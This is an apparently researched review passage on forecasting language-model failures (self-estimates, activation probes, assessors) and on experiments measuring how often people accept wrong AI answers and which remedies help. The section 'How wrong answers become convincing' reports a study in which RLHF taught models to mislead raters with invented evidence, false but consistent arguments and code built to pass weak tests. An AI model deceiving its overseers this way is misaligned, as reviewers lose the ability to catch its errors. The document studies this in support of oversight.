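A user could ask a model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks, asking for an estimate before the model attempted each task, and every model tested overestimated its success rate. The experiment covered only models without extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the task while reasoning, before it gave an estimate. *RPRA* (2026) found that models' forecasts of their own performance varied widely from one dataset to another. Reasoning models' forecasts were often better, while small models typically did no better than guessing.

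Researchers can also try to predict failure from a model's internal state instead of from what it says. Before a language model writes anything, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers called *activations*. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested whether these numbers can predict failure. They had each model answer practice questions several times, recorded how often it succeeded, and saved the activations at the end of each prompt. They then fitted a *linear probe*, which predicts success by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results, and tested it on new questions.

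The main comparison used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for secondary school students was known. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. As effort rose from low to high, the correlation between the problems' difficulty for students and the difficulty the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. For a random pair of problems, the two measures would agree on which is harder about 73% of the time at low effort and 65% at high effort. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did.

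This drop doesn't prove that the model's actual failures match what students find hard less closely, because the probe also became less accurate. The correlation between its predictions and the model's real success rate on these problems fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and noisier predictions tend to correlate less with any other measure.

On three other sets of mathematics problems, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A more complex probe kept most of its predictive accuracy on this task (AUROC 0.76 at high effort) but did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates on the competition problems. The signal may therefore still be there at high effort, but it is harder to extract.

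The visible features of a question predict errors less well. A predictor that used only the question's words had an AUROC of 0.68 at low effort and 0.58 at high effort. One that used only the question's length fell from 0.62 to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. The length of the model's reasoning is also an unreliable predictor of errors, because the model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them easily.

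The probes predicted how hard questions were for students, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much more accurately than they predicted the model's own chance of success. But models do poorly when asked to estimate student difficulty in words. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual difficulty, and GPT-4.1's had 0.44. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that activations can contain information that a model's stated estimates leave out.

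Probes also work for code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone scored 0.66, and the researchers removed its linear effect from the activations to keep the probe from relying on it.

Ordinary users can't see activations, and outside researchers can study them only in models whose developers release the weights. But a developer could run a probe on every question and use the result to warn the user or switch to another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options for each question, weighing the predicted chance of success against cost. On one mathematics benchmark, this method matched the accuracy of the best single option at 70% lower cost.

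### Assessors and the predictably valid region

An assessor can also work from the question alone, so it can be used with closed models. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, propose measuring how useful such an assessor is by scoring each model and assessor as a pair. Scoring only how well the assessor predicts would favour a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable.

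Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. An assessor ranks the questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly, and the user keeps the top-ranked questions and rejects the rest. The table compares two invented assessors for the same model.

| Questions kept | Questions rejected | Right answers with the weaker assessor | Right answers with the better assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
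| 20 | 80 | 18 (90%) | 20 (100%) |
| 40 | 60 | 35 (88%) | 38 (95%) |
| 60 | 40 | 50 (83%) | 54 (90%) |
| 80 | 20 | 64 (80%) | 66 (83%) |
| 100 | 0 | 75 (75%) | 75 (75%) |

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the model's accuracy on the questions kept against the share rejected. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions the user can keep without exceeding a chosen error rate. If the user tolerates 20% errors, they can keep 80 questions with either assessor. At 10%, they can keep 20 with the weaker assessor and 60 with the better one. At 5%, they can keep none with the weaker assessor and 40 with the better one. These counts use only the cut-offs in the table. A perfect assessor would rank all 75 right answers first, so the user could keep 78 questions at 5%. An assessor that guesses would leave accuracy at about 75% however many questions the user rejected, so the user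 could keep none at any of these limits.

If the order within each group of 20 is random, the weaker assessor has an AUROC of 0.68 and the better one has an AUROC of 0.80. A moderate difference in AUROC can therefore determine whether a cautious user can rely on the model at all.

A more accurate model also enlarges the region. If a model is right 96% of the time, someone who tolerates 5% errors can keep every question without an assessor, but someone who tolerates only 1% still needs a good assessor.

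Pacchiardi and colleagues tested simple assessors on 41 models. They converted the text of each question into numbers in four different ways and trained three classifiers on each model's record of right and wrong answers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Most assessors performed close to guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. As in the example, the best pairs had large valid regions when the required accuracy was 80%, but these shrank drastically at 90% and were almost empty for every assessor above 95%. The best pair at one accuracy level was not always the best at another.

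Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online forecasting challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than random guessing at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly.

### Unfamiliar questions

An assessor may learn which topics or phrases were associated with failure in its training data, but these patterns may not hold elsewhere. When Pacchiardi and colleagues took assessors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks, the valid regions were even smaller.

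Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to solve this by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding what other people think. Ratings mostly run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and checked its ratings against human ones.

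The same scales describe a model's abilities. An ability of 4 on a scale means the model succeeds about half the time on questions that demand level 4 on that scale and no more than level 4 on any other. If a question's demand exceeds the model's ability on one scale, that predicts a failure and suggests a reason for it. For more precise predictions, the researchers trained an assessor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor based on word embeddings (numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives average AUROCs over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

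| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings had little or no advantage over the fine-tuned model, although their assessor took seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned model. On new tasks and new benchmarks, they did better than both the fine-tuned model and the word embeddings, which were no better than guessing on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves many failures unpredicted. The 0.84 may also overstate how well the assessor predicts individual failures, because the questions came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, and an assessor can score well partly by separating easy benchmarks from hard ones. It might be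 less useful for finding the wrong answers in a single exam.

Predictability dropped the most for o1, the strongest of the 15 models. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the drop on new material mainly to a lack of variety in their data, which left many combinations of demands uncovered, and also to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models. If they are right, more varied and harder training questions should help. But models have become much stronger since then, so the questions need to keep getting harder too.

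*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors trained on models' internal states also stop working well on unfamiliar data. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics would work on code.

### Success on a related task

Many users have neither a probe nor an assessor, and judge a model by trying it on a similar task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how informative this is. They had four models predict one column of a table from the others, using 31 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and social surveys. With a household survey, for instance, a model might predict whether each person owns a home, and then whether their commute is longer than average. Varying the predicted column gave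 316 tasks.

GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 on the main tasks, but its results ranged from above 0.9 to no better than guessing, often within the same dataset. Differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for 81% of the variation, and differences between datasets accounted for the rest. A user who finds that the model predicts home ownership well has therefore learned little about how well it will predict commuting times.

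Some of this variation arises because nobody can predict certain columns well. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each result by that of a conventional program trained on the correct answers. The share of variation that lay between datasets then rose to 53%, so the model was relatively strong in some subjects. These relative strengths matter to a researcher studying the model's skills, but a user who acts on its predictions needs to know how often they are right, whatever the reason for the errors.

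The pattern of a model's predictions on cases without recorded answers was a better guide to its performance than its rating of its own skill at the task. For example, a model that gives nearly the same score to every person in a survey has probably extracted nothing useful from the data. Ren and colleagues recommend such checks for deciding which tasks are worth pursuing, but advise testing predictions against known answers when the stakes are high.

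## Experiments on users: how often people accept wrong answers

Users who can't foresee a wrong answer may still notice it when they read it. To measure how often they do, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they follow. The override rate covers only the wrong answers, so the results below also include how people treated the right ones. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise defines appropriate reliance as distinguishing right advice from wrong and acting on the distinction.

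### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave describe three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

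Most participants had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification, so about half of its answers were wrong.

The first experiment was a laboratory study of 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the problems. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, an override rate of 20.2% for wrong answers.

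| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Many people who gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot would have thought of that tempting answer themselves, so the chatbot didn't cause all of these errors. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of those problems. If it affected only the people who consulted it, then every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed the wrong answer in about 80 of those 100 consultations, so in roughly two thirds of those 80 cases they would probably have been wrong without the chatbot.

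People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, with or without the chatbot, but the time limit had no reliable effect on how selectively they followed the chatbot.

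The third experiment tested pay and feedback on 450 people. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. Their override rate was 42.3%, against 20.0% for the others. They also followed more of the model's correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than just more suspicious.

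However, the improvement looks less impressive when compared with results from the one problem each participant solved without the chatbot. Pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on that problem, and from 30.7% to 45.5% when a wrong chatbot was available. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and about 19 in the paid group. Pay and feedback made people better at solving puzzles and at rejecting wrong answers, but they didn't reduce the drop in accuracy that wrong answers caused. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which let people discover how often the chatbot was wrong.

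Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the problem in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%. People who reported more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking followed them less often.

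Shaw and Nave use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting AI answers with little scrutiny, and they count it every time a participant followed a wrong answer. That count is too broad because it would include someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then found that the chatbot agreed.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer, but people who aren't sure can often decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

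In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the results for 843 people in one of these experiments, where the paid groups saw a reminder of this rule with every question. The last column is what remains after the first two.

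| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, these averages work out to a loss over the six questions of about 3 cents for people without AI and 36 cents for people with it. The share of right answers was also lower with AI, so some participants must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

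Money made people ask for advice less often, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. It also made them slightly more willing to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect but found no evidence that it did.

One of the paid experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, even though those with AI got only 10% of the questions right. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1%.

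The error rate in these experiments is artificial. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Doing so would then often be good, since people would be replacing ignorance with a correct answer.

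### Checking a model's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used errors a model had made itself. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled AI oversight work, such as judging whether an agent's plan was safe, a model was being deceptive or a factual claim was true.

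The researchers combined three raters' answers to each item by vote. Without help, the combined answers were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Sonnet then gave some raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. To discourage raters from simply taking the top suggestion, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence.

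With this help, the committees were right on 61.7% of items, almost the same as before, because two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The table shows the percentages as counts for 1,000 items.

| | Items | Committee right without help | Committee right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's own answer is wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet's own answer is right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
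| All items | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which means they caught 44% fewer of the model's mistakes. This drop is barely noticeable in overall accuracy.

A different form of help gave similar results. Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of tasks, raters had to identify detailed plans that would be unsafe for an agent to carry out. They identified 89.7% of these without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

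Showing raters several candidate answers rarely helped them when Sonnet's first choice was wrong. Even when another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose it only 11% of the time in a test of detecting lies and 16% of the time in a test about emotional conversations. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's first choice, so Sonnet's wrong choices seem to have looked plausible to them too.

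Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. On two factual datasets, the benchmarked models could search the web but the assistants that helped users couldn't, which may explain part of a 26-point drop on one of the datasets. The researchers also selected tasks on which models scored below 70%, so errors were much more common than in most everyday use.

An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), looked only at items on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of these 122 items wrong. Participants who saw its two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. An override rate can therefore overstate how well human reviewers protect against errors, because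 they may replace one wrong answer with another.

### Consultants, doctors and patients

Experienced people make similar mistakes in their own field. The best-known example is the experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier", which Dell'Acqua and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal in March 2026. Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 758 Boston Consulting Group employees one of two kinds of assignment to complete with or without GPT-4.

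On product innovation tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the answer depended on both figures in a spreadsheet and clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the clues. Consultants without AI solved the case 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts.

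This was one case with a 2023 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about consultants' work today. But most of these people could have solved the case by themselves, so it is hard to blame the wrong answers on ignorance.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar problem among 44 doctors in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

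Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale that covered their diagnoses, evidence and next steps, while those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages include the three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the other three, correct first diagnoses for those patients fell by about 29 percentage points, twice the average drop.

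The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It had no untrained group either. The 20 hours of training may have helped, but they weren't enough to make the errors harmless.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which long experience gave radiologists more protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced rated 82.3% correctly. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no language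 model was involved, so the study measures the effect of advice that people believe comes from an AI.

Members of the public may also not know what to tell the model. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial of nearly 1,300 people, published in *Nature Medicine*. Participants read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out, and had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. People who used a language model made no better decisions than a control group who used other sources, such as online searches, or their own judgement.

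The same models did well on tests of medical knowledge, so the problem arose in the conversations. Users often left out information the model needed, and small differences in how they worded a question led to very different answers. The replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart. The trial doesn't give an override rate, since some participants received a poor answer because of what they had typed, and others failed to recognise a good recommendation. It also provides no evidence that the models made people's decisions worse than usual.

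### How wrong answers become convincing

Part of the difficulty may come from how developers train models. RLHF rewards outputs that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers, so a model can earn more reward by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive.

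A small Llama model was trained to answer questions about texts of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. Its reward came from a program that imitated human judgements of such arguments. Human raters then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and earned twice as much if they chose correctly.

RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but raters approved its answers more often. The raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. To check that this wasn't just due to different questions, the researchers looked at questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Raters accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments.

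In a second experiment, a model was trained to write short programs and got a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Raters, who had ten minutes and could run the code, had an error rate of 31.3% before the training and 45.7% after it. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, but many of them still didn't work.

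Both models were tiny by current standards, and the raters had little time. The programming reward was also unusually weak, since developers can run far more than two tests. The experiments show that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how much it has done so in the models people use now.

Users' habits also affect how often they accept wrong answers. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, while they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's output, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice. For these two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final work.

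In the travel task, participants with high overreliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at once, and didn't edit it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the other tasks, participants with low overreliance tended to read the instructions closely at the start, and to read the chatbot's answer once and then work independently. Those with high overreliance tended to return to the chatbot for each decision.

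A few participants hesitated and questioned the chatbot but eventually accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so asking it again was not a useful check.

These patterns are correlations, and the method partly explains one of them. A person who pastes more text into an itinerary will usually carry over more of the planted errors, however carefully they read it. The set-up also encouraged reliance, because participants were told to use the chatbot and the researchers set the time limits so that people would need it.

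### When following a wrong answer makes sense

A sensible person who follows a usually reliable adviser will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that a next step is to study when it is beneficial. Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

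Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user working alone is right 46% of the time, about as often as people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If their errors are independent, the chatbot will be right and the user wrong on 0.95 × 0.54 ≈ 51% of questions, and the user will be right and the chatbot wrong on 0.05 × 0.46 ≈ 2%. When exactly one of them is right, the odds are therefore about 22 to 1 that it is the chatbot. A user who has no way to check the answers should always follow the chatbot, which gives an override rate of zero.

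Shaw and Nave's results support this argument more than their talk of surrender suggests. People with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the problems, compared with 46% for people without it. They solved 71.0% when the advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve 0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5 ≈ 69%. In 1,000 problems, compared with people without the chatbot, they would gain about 239 right answers from good advice and lose about 7 to bad advice.

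The benefit was smaller for people who could do well alone. The paid group in the third experiment solved 64.2% of problems without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help them.

Rejecting more answers could also do harm. In the first experiment, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. Because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, about 73% of the answers they rejected really were wrong. With a chatbot that is wrong only 5% of the time, the same habits would produce these results for 1,000 answers:

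| | Answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Right | 950 | 69 |

Only about 13% of the rejected answers would be wrong, or about 22% even with the paid group's better judgement. A user who doubts an answer and looks it up loses only some time, but one who replaces it with a guess will usually make things worse.

The high error rates in these experiments therefore exaggerate the total harm wrong answers do to people who use a good model for ordinary questions, but not necessarily how often people accept each wrong answer. Participants who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, and people can check less when errors are rare, as the earlier section on theory explains. People could well override wrong answers less often in everyday use than in these experiments.

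### What remains after the objection

The objection applies most strongly to conclusions drawn from the override rate alone. Discrimination, meaning how well people separate wrong answers from right ones, is a fairer measure. It compares the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, so the share of wrong answers in the experiment doesn't enter the calculation, although it may change how people behave. When people can only accept or reject an answer, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates.

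| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.56 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.53 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per problem | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.48 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.54 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 0.67 |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 39.0% | 23.0% | 0.58 |

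Without pay and feedback, every result is close to what guessing would give, and close to the AUROC of about 0.6 that Steyvers and colleagues found when people rated their confidence in a model's answers. Similarly, people's stated confidence in Shaw and Nave's third experiment didn't differ significantly between problems on which the chatbot was right and problems on which it was wrong, although it was somewhat higher on problems that they solved.

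A person who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones may still do best by following them all, so poor discrimination is not irrational in itself. But such a person provides almost no protection against the AI's errors, which matters whenever an organisation counts on a human reviewer as a safeguard.

The paid group's result is also hard to explain as sensible deference to a better judge. These participants rejected twice as many wrong answers while following slightly more of the right ones, so at least some people could tell right answers from wrong ones when they tried. The others may have been unwilling to make the effort for no reward, which is reasonable in an online survey. It would be much less reasonable for a doctor or a lawyer, but these experiments involved only small sums, so they can't show how much harder people try when a mistake is serious.

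*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who relies on the AI just as often as they do. A simplified version of this comparison can be applied to Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which participants followed about 86% of the answers they consulted. An ideal decision-maker who followed the same share would have accepted every right answer and rejected about 27% of the wrong ones, while the participants rejected 20%. Choosing better which answers to follow, without following fewer, could therefore have helped only a little. To catch most of the errors, participants would also have had to reject many more answers, which is worthwhile only if they can tell which ones to reject.

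Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments only partly address the objection that following a chatbot's advice can be sensible delegation. They establish overtrust, since participants were highly confident in advice that was almost worthless on these questions. They also show that a fluent answer can displace knowledge a person already has. But participants didn't know the advice was almost always wrong, so its inaccuracy doesn't rule out sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it does. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a uniform. The experiments don't show that people would have followed the advice after learning how poor it was.

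The findings of Shi and colleagues hold up best because the errors were the models' own, not artificial ones. Each rater may have been reasonable to trust Sonnet, which was slightly more accurate than a committee of unaided raters. But Sonnet and the unaided raters made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the committee had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With the model's help, raters could correct fewer of its errors, which removed much of the reason for asking them. One aim of the remedies in the next section is to help raters without losing those corrections.

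None of these experiments measured how often people override a model's own errors when those errors are as rare as they are in everyday use. Such a study would have to be very large. If a model is wrong on 1% of items, collecting 1,000 judgements of wrong answers takes about 100,000 judgements, nearly three times as many as Shi and colleagues collected.

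## Trials of remedies: warnings, explanations and stated uncertainty

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by showing warnings, confidence scores, explanations and links alongside chatbots' answers. A remedy can make people accept fewer wrong answers by helping them tell wrong answers from right ones, or by making them doubt every answer. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a designer tries three changes.

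| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| A warning that makes people doubt every answer | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| An explanation that makes every answer more convincing | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| A link that people use to check the answer | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

The last column measures discrimination, and a difference of zero is no better than guessing. A researcher who recorded only wrong answers would count the warning as a success, because people accept a third fewer of them. But if 950 of 1,000 answers are right, people who see the warning accept 10 fewer wrong answers and 190 fewer right ones. With the link, they accept 12 or 13 fewer wrong answers and about 48 more right ones.

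General doubt can still be worthwhile when errors can do serious harm. A hospital might accept 190 needless checks to avoid 10 wrong doses. But general doubt doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three invented patients. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students who saw a prominent warning switched in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for those who saw none.

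The title overstates this result. The confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the share of students who switched. Few students in either group took the advice, so a warning had little overreliance to reduce. The researchers had also given each patient signs of both diagnoses, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the trial can't show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

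Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to learn how people respond to errors by systems such as a company's customer-service chatbot. Few of the studies tested such a system, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, one set of measures made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

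Nearly all of these studies measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but few measured whether people suspected an error or tried to check. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people ignored it, suspected an error but didn't check, or checked and missed the error, and these failures need different remedies.

Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments on three kinds of task in which this helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. This fits Gans's theory, in which users can't see where a model is weak. However, a developer can describe only the weaknesses it has already found.

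Some general warnings may also help. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people rated invented content as less accurate, particularly when they had a warning or search results.

### Stated uncertainty

A confidence statement can be more useful than a general warning because it can vary from answer to answer. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording could narrow the calibration and discrimination gaps described earlier. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and 179 people estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates closely followed the wording.

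The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects this confidence, they kept only the judgements where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, both gaps were narrower than with the models' ordinary explanations. The result is a simulation, since no group saw only matched wording. The researchers also chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the wording probably distinguished between answers more than it would with an ordinary set of questions.

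People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone who learns that a model is unsure about answer B to a physics question still has to choose among A, C and D, and most participants didn't know enough physics to do so. Outside the experiment, they could have used accurate wording about the model's confidence to decide when to look up the answer.

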